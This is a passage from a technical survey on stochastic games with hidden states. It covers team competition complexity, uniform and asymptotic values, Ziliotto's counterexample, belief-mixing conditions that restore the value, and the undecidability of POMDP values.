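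When the state is hidden, the agent generally needs memory, and nature can exploit what it observes during play. In a small example with two uncertain probabilities, the agent can secure $66\tfrac23$ if nature has to fix both at the start, but only $65\tfrac12$ if nature can choose again later. The agent's best policy happens to be the same in both cases.

Researchers did not always state these assumptions explicitly. Of the six earlier methods that Bovy and colleagues classify, four let nature choose again at every step after seeing the action, and two make it choose once in advance. One of the four, by Saghafian (2018), defines its problem in terms of a single fixed but unknown model, but its algorithm solves the game in which nature chooses at every step. Bovy and colleagues prove that the finite-horizon game has a value even though nature has infinitely many choices, but they leave the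 question open for the discounted infinite-horizon game.

### Competing teams

Finding a guarantee is harder still when each side is a team whose members see different things. In *Competition Adds Complexity*, Goldsmith and Mundhenk consider two teams of equal size, with a horizon no longer than the description of the game, and ask whether the first team has policies that give each of its members a positive expected reward whatever the second team does. For teams of two or more, this problem is complete for NEXP$^{\text{NP}}$, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve in exponential time with an oracle that answers any question in NP in one step. The corresponding problem for agents with a common reward is complete for NEXP, the same class without the oracle.

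A machine can guess the first team's policies and build them into a new, exponentially larger game in which only the second team acts. It then uses the extra help once, to check that no reply by the second team spoils the result. To show that the problem is this hard, Goldsmith and Mundhenk extend the tiling puzzle used for Dec-POMDPs. In their version, the question is whether some correct tiling has a last row that cannot be the first row of any correct tiling. The first team has to know such a tiling, and the second team tries to continue from its last row.

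Their policies are deterministic, so the question differs slightly from whether the game's value is positive. In matching pennies, a player can guarantee 0.5 by randomising but only 0 with a deterministic policy.

Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, calls this "all-out" competition, because the first team must prepare even for opponents that harm themselves to harm it. In the alternative, "self-preserving" competition, the first team needs a policy that gives each of its members a positive expected reward against at least one reply by the second team, and against every reply that gives all members of the second team a positive expected reward.

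The all-out and self-preserving questions have different answers in the version of the common message game where agent 2 can abort. Aborting would give both agents −1, so the answer to the all-out question is no. The answer to the self-preserving question is yes, because whenever agent 2's expected reward is positive, agent 1's is the same.

Allen proves that the self-preserving question is NEXP$^{\text{NP}}$-complete for teams of any size, including one agent against one. The proof can use single agents because the two rivals check each other's tilings. If their tiles don't fit together, both are penalised, so a rival that wants a positive reward has to answer correctly. In the all-out problem, a rival might answer wrongly just to hurt the other, so each team needs a second member to confirm the first member's answers. As of 2015, the exact complexity of the all-out problem was still unknown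 for a first team with only one member.

Self-preservation is a weak notion of rationality, since an opponent satisfies it by expecting any positive reward, even when another policy would earn far more. It also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 2 to agent 2's rewards in the message game would leave its preferences unchanged, but aborting would become a self-preserving reply.

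### From discounted rewards to a long-run average

The guarantees so far assume a fixed horizon or discount factor. In many problems nobody knows how long the interaction will last, only that it will be long. The long-run average reward is then the natural candidate for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the exact horizon.

Let $\lambda=1-\gamma$, and let $v_\lambda$ be the value of a game with opposed rewards when agent 1 maximises the discounted average $\lambda\sum_t(1-\lambda)^t R_1$. The weights sum to 1, so $v_\lambda$ is on the same scale as the reward for one step. An agent with a small $\lambda$ is patient. Let $v_n$ be the value when agent 1 maximises its average reward over $n$ steps. If $v_\lambda$ and $v_n$ approach the same number as $\lambda$ goes to zero and $n$ goes to infinity, game theorists call that number the asymptotic value.

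A uniform value is a stronger requirement. The game has uniform value $v$ if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, agent 1 has a single policy that secures at least $v-\varepsilon$ on average over every sufficiently long horizon, and agent 2 has a single policy that holds agent 1 to at most $v+\varepsilon$ over the same horizons. The agents then don't need to know when the game will end. Neyman proves that if a game has a uniform value, each agent also has a nearly optimal policy that remains nearly optimal when its estimate of the discount factor is slightly off.

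Such policies may have to depend on the past even if everyone sees the state. Neyman cites a game called the Big Match. In every round, agent 2 picks 0 or 1 and agent 1 tries to predict the choice, getting 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first time agent 1 predicts 1, the game freezes, and agent 1 gets that round's reward forever. The uniform value is 0.5. But if agent 1 predicts 1 with the same positive probability in every round, agent 2 can keep picking 0 until the game freezes at a reward of 0. If agent 1 never predicts 1, agent 2 can always pick 1, and agent 1 again gets 0. To secure nearly 0.5, agent 1 has to adjust its probabilities to what agent 2 has done so far.

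Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that every stochastic game between two agents with opposed rewards has a uniform value if it has finitely many states and actions and both agents see the state. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite POMDP also has one. So neither a second agent with opposed rewards nor a hidden state is enough on its own to rule out a uniform value. Mertens conjectured in 1986 that every finite game with opposed rewards has an asymptotic value, even if the state is hidden.

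### A game whose value never settles

In *Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, Ziliotto (2016) disproved the conjecture with a game that has seven states and two actions per agent. Four of the states give agent 1 a reward of 1 and the other three give it 0, whatever the agents do. Each agent makes the decisions in the states it wants to leave, which are the reward-1 states for agent 2 and the reward-0 states for agent 1.

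The agent in charge can continue or quit. Quitting normally moves the game to the other side, but if the hidden state is dangerous, the game gets stuck forever at the reward the agent wanted to escape. On arrival, the state is certainly dangerous. Each time agent 1 continues, both agents see a good or a bad signal with equal probability. After $n$ good signals in a row, the probability of danger is $2^{-n}$. After a bad signal, the state is certainly dangerous again.

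Agent 1 therefore faces a trade-off. To reduce the risk to $r=2^{-n}$ it needs $n$ good signals in a row, which takes about $2/r$ steps on average. Meanwhile it earns nothing, and the wait uses up a share of about $2\lambda/r$ of the total discounted weight that remains. Its loss on each visit is approximately

$$r+\frac{2\lambda}{r}$$

This is lowest at $r=\sqrt{2\lambda}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{2\lambda}$. A more patient agent waits longer and takes a smaller risk.

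Agent 2 has the same trade-off, except that only every second good signal in a row reduces the risk. So agent 2 can only choose among risks of 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, while agent 1 can choose among 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

When $\lambda=1/512$, the ideal risk is 1/16, which both agents can choose, so their losses are equal. When $\lambda=1/2048$, the ideal risk is 1/32. Agent 1 can choose it and loses about 0.0625 per visit. Agent 2 has to choose between 1/16, which is too risky, and 1/64, which takes too long. Either way it loses about 0.078 per visit, 25% more than agent 1. When $\lambda=1/8192$, the ideal risk is 1/64, and both agents can choose it again.

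Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the losses of agents 1 and 2 per visit. On each visit to agent 2's side, a share $A_2$ of the remaining weight goes to steps that pay 1. On each visit to agent 1's side, a share $A_1$ goes to steps that pay 0. When both losses are small, the value of the game is therefore close to

$$v_\lambda\approx\frac{A_2}{A_1+A_2}$$

As the discount rate $\lambda$ goes to zero, the value $v_\lambda$ tends to 1/2 along the rates at which both agents can choose the ideal risk, and to $1.25/2.25=5/9$ along those at which only agent 1 can. The two cases keep alternating, so $v_\lambda$ has no limit and the game has no uniform value.

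Private information can't be the cause, because the agents see the same signals and each other's actions, and always hold the same belief about the state. The regress of agents predicting each other's predictions plays no part either, because each agent's best waiting rule is the same whatever the other does. Treating the common belief as a visible state turns the game into an ordinary stochastic game, but one with infinitely many states, and Mertens and Neyman's theorem covers only games with finitely many.

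The calculation also suggests why a second agent matters. Both losses shrink to zero as $\lambda$ does, including the extra loss from agent 2's coarser choices. A lone agent's value depends on the size of its own loss, so a 25% increase in that loss makes no difference in the limit. With two agents, the value depends on the ratio of the losses, which keeps switching between 1 and 1.25 as $\lambda$ shrinks.

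The gap between 1/2 and 5/9 may look harmless, but Ziliotto generalises the game so that only every $r$-th good signal helps agent 1 and only every $2r$-th helps agent 2. The value then alternates between limits of 1/2 and

$$\frac{2^r+2^{-r}}{2^r+2^{-r}+2}$$

which is 0.94 for $r=5$ and approaches 1 as $r$ grows. For large enough $r$ the values $v_n$ of the finite-horizon games don't converge either. Other variants have no limit even though neither agent gets any signal about the state, or one agent sees the state and the other gets no signal.

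Sometimes a game has no limit value because time is divided into steps. *Limit Value in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration* (Novikov, 2024) shortens each step to a duration $h$ and makes the rewards and the probabilities of leaving a state proportional to $h$. It describes a game with public signals that has no limit value when $h=1$, but has one if $h$ goes to zero first, so that the agents act almost continuously, and $\lambda$ goes to zero afterwards. In a finite game with a visible state, either both limits exist and are equal or neither exists.

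### Conditions that restore the value

Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition*, look for games with a hidden state and public signals in which the problem can't arise. Their condition requires the agents' common belief to keep losing track of where it started. More precisely, for every $\varepsilon>0$ there must be a number of steps $m$ and a probability $\delta>0$ such that, for any pair of policies, some fixed belief $\bar b$ satisfies

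$$\Pr\big(\lVert b_m-\bar b\rVert_1\le\varepsilon\big)\ge\delta\qquad\text{for every starting belief}$$

where $b_m$ is the belief after $m$ steps. Ziliotto's game fails the condition because of the two states in which it can get stuck. An agent that knows it is stuck at a reward of 0 and one that knows it is stuck at a reward of 1 will never come to hold similar beliefs.

Every game that meets the condition has a uniform value, which is the same for all starting beliefs. To prove this, Chatterjee and colleagues replace the infinitely many beliefs with a finite grid and a limited record of recent signals and actions. This gives a finite stochastic game with a visible state, which has a uniform value by the theorem of Mertens and Neyman. Small errors from the grid do not build up, because the beliefs in the two games repeatedly come close to each other again. A finer grid gives a better approximation.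 If one can compute suitable $m$ and $\delta$ for each $\varepsilon$, the method gives an algorithm for approximating the value to any accuracy.

The condition holds, for example, if, whatever the agents do, each state can be followed by any other state and any signal with positive probability. It also holds in games without signals if the effect of the starting belief fades under every sequence of actions. Chatterjee and colleagues extend this fading condition to games with signals in a natural way, then adapt Ziliotto's construction to produce a game that satisfies the extended condition but has no uniform value.

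### Values that exist but cannot be computed

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that no algorithm can approximate the uniform value of every finite POMDP, even if the agent gets no observations. Without observations, the agent's plan is just a sequence of actions. An algorithm can test longer and longer sequences and record the best average reward so far, but it has no general way to tell when a longer sequence would no longer help. Policies with finite memory can get arbitrarily close to the uniform value of a POMDP, but there is no general way to compute in advance how much memory they need.

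The POMDP has a right answer that no general method can find, whereas Ziliotto's game has no single answer to what a very patient agent can secure, even though $v_\lambda$ is well defined for each $\lambda$ and easy to calculate from the formulas above. The table summarises the results for finite models, with opposed rewards where there are two agents and public signals where the state is hidden.

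| Model | Does a uniform value exist? | Can an algorithm approximate it? | Can an algorithm compare it exactly with a given number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, visible state | always | yes | yes |
| One agent, hidden state | always | not in general | not in general |
| Two agents, hidden state, belief condition holds | always | yes, with computable $m$ and $\delta$ | not in general |
| Two agents, hidden state, no condition | not always | not in general | not in general |

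Neither failure affects discounted rewards with a fixed $\gamma<1$, because a long enough finite horizon then gives a good approximation.

### Three or more agents

In a finite stochastic game with a visible state and any number of agents, each agent can work out a long-run guarantee by treating all the others as a single opponent with exactly opposite rewards and applying the theorem of Mertens and Neyman. The actual opponents may be unable to keep its reward down to that amount, as in the example with two coins.

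If the agents have different rewards, the counterpart of the uniform value is a uniform equilibrium payoff. This is a list of average rewards, one per agent, that the agents can nearly achieve with policies that are close to a Nash equilibrium for every sufficiently long horizon. Neyman lists the main classes of finite stochastic games known to have one: all games with two agents, games with three agents in which the state can change only once, and games in which the agents move one at a time and see everything. It is not known whether all finite stochastic games with three or more agents have one, even though everyone sees the state.

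Games with a hidden state do not always have a uniform equilibrium payoff. If a game with opposed rewards has one, $v_n$ must converge, and in some of Ziliotto's games $v_n$ does not converge. Adding a third agent that has no influence and always gets the same reward would not change this, so the open problem for hidden-state games with three or more agents is to find conditions under which a uniform equilibrium payoff exists.
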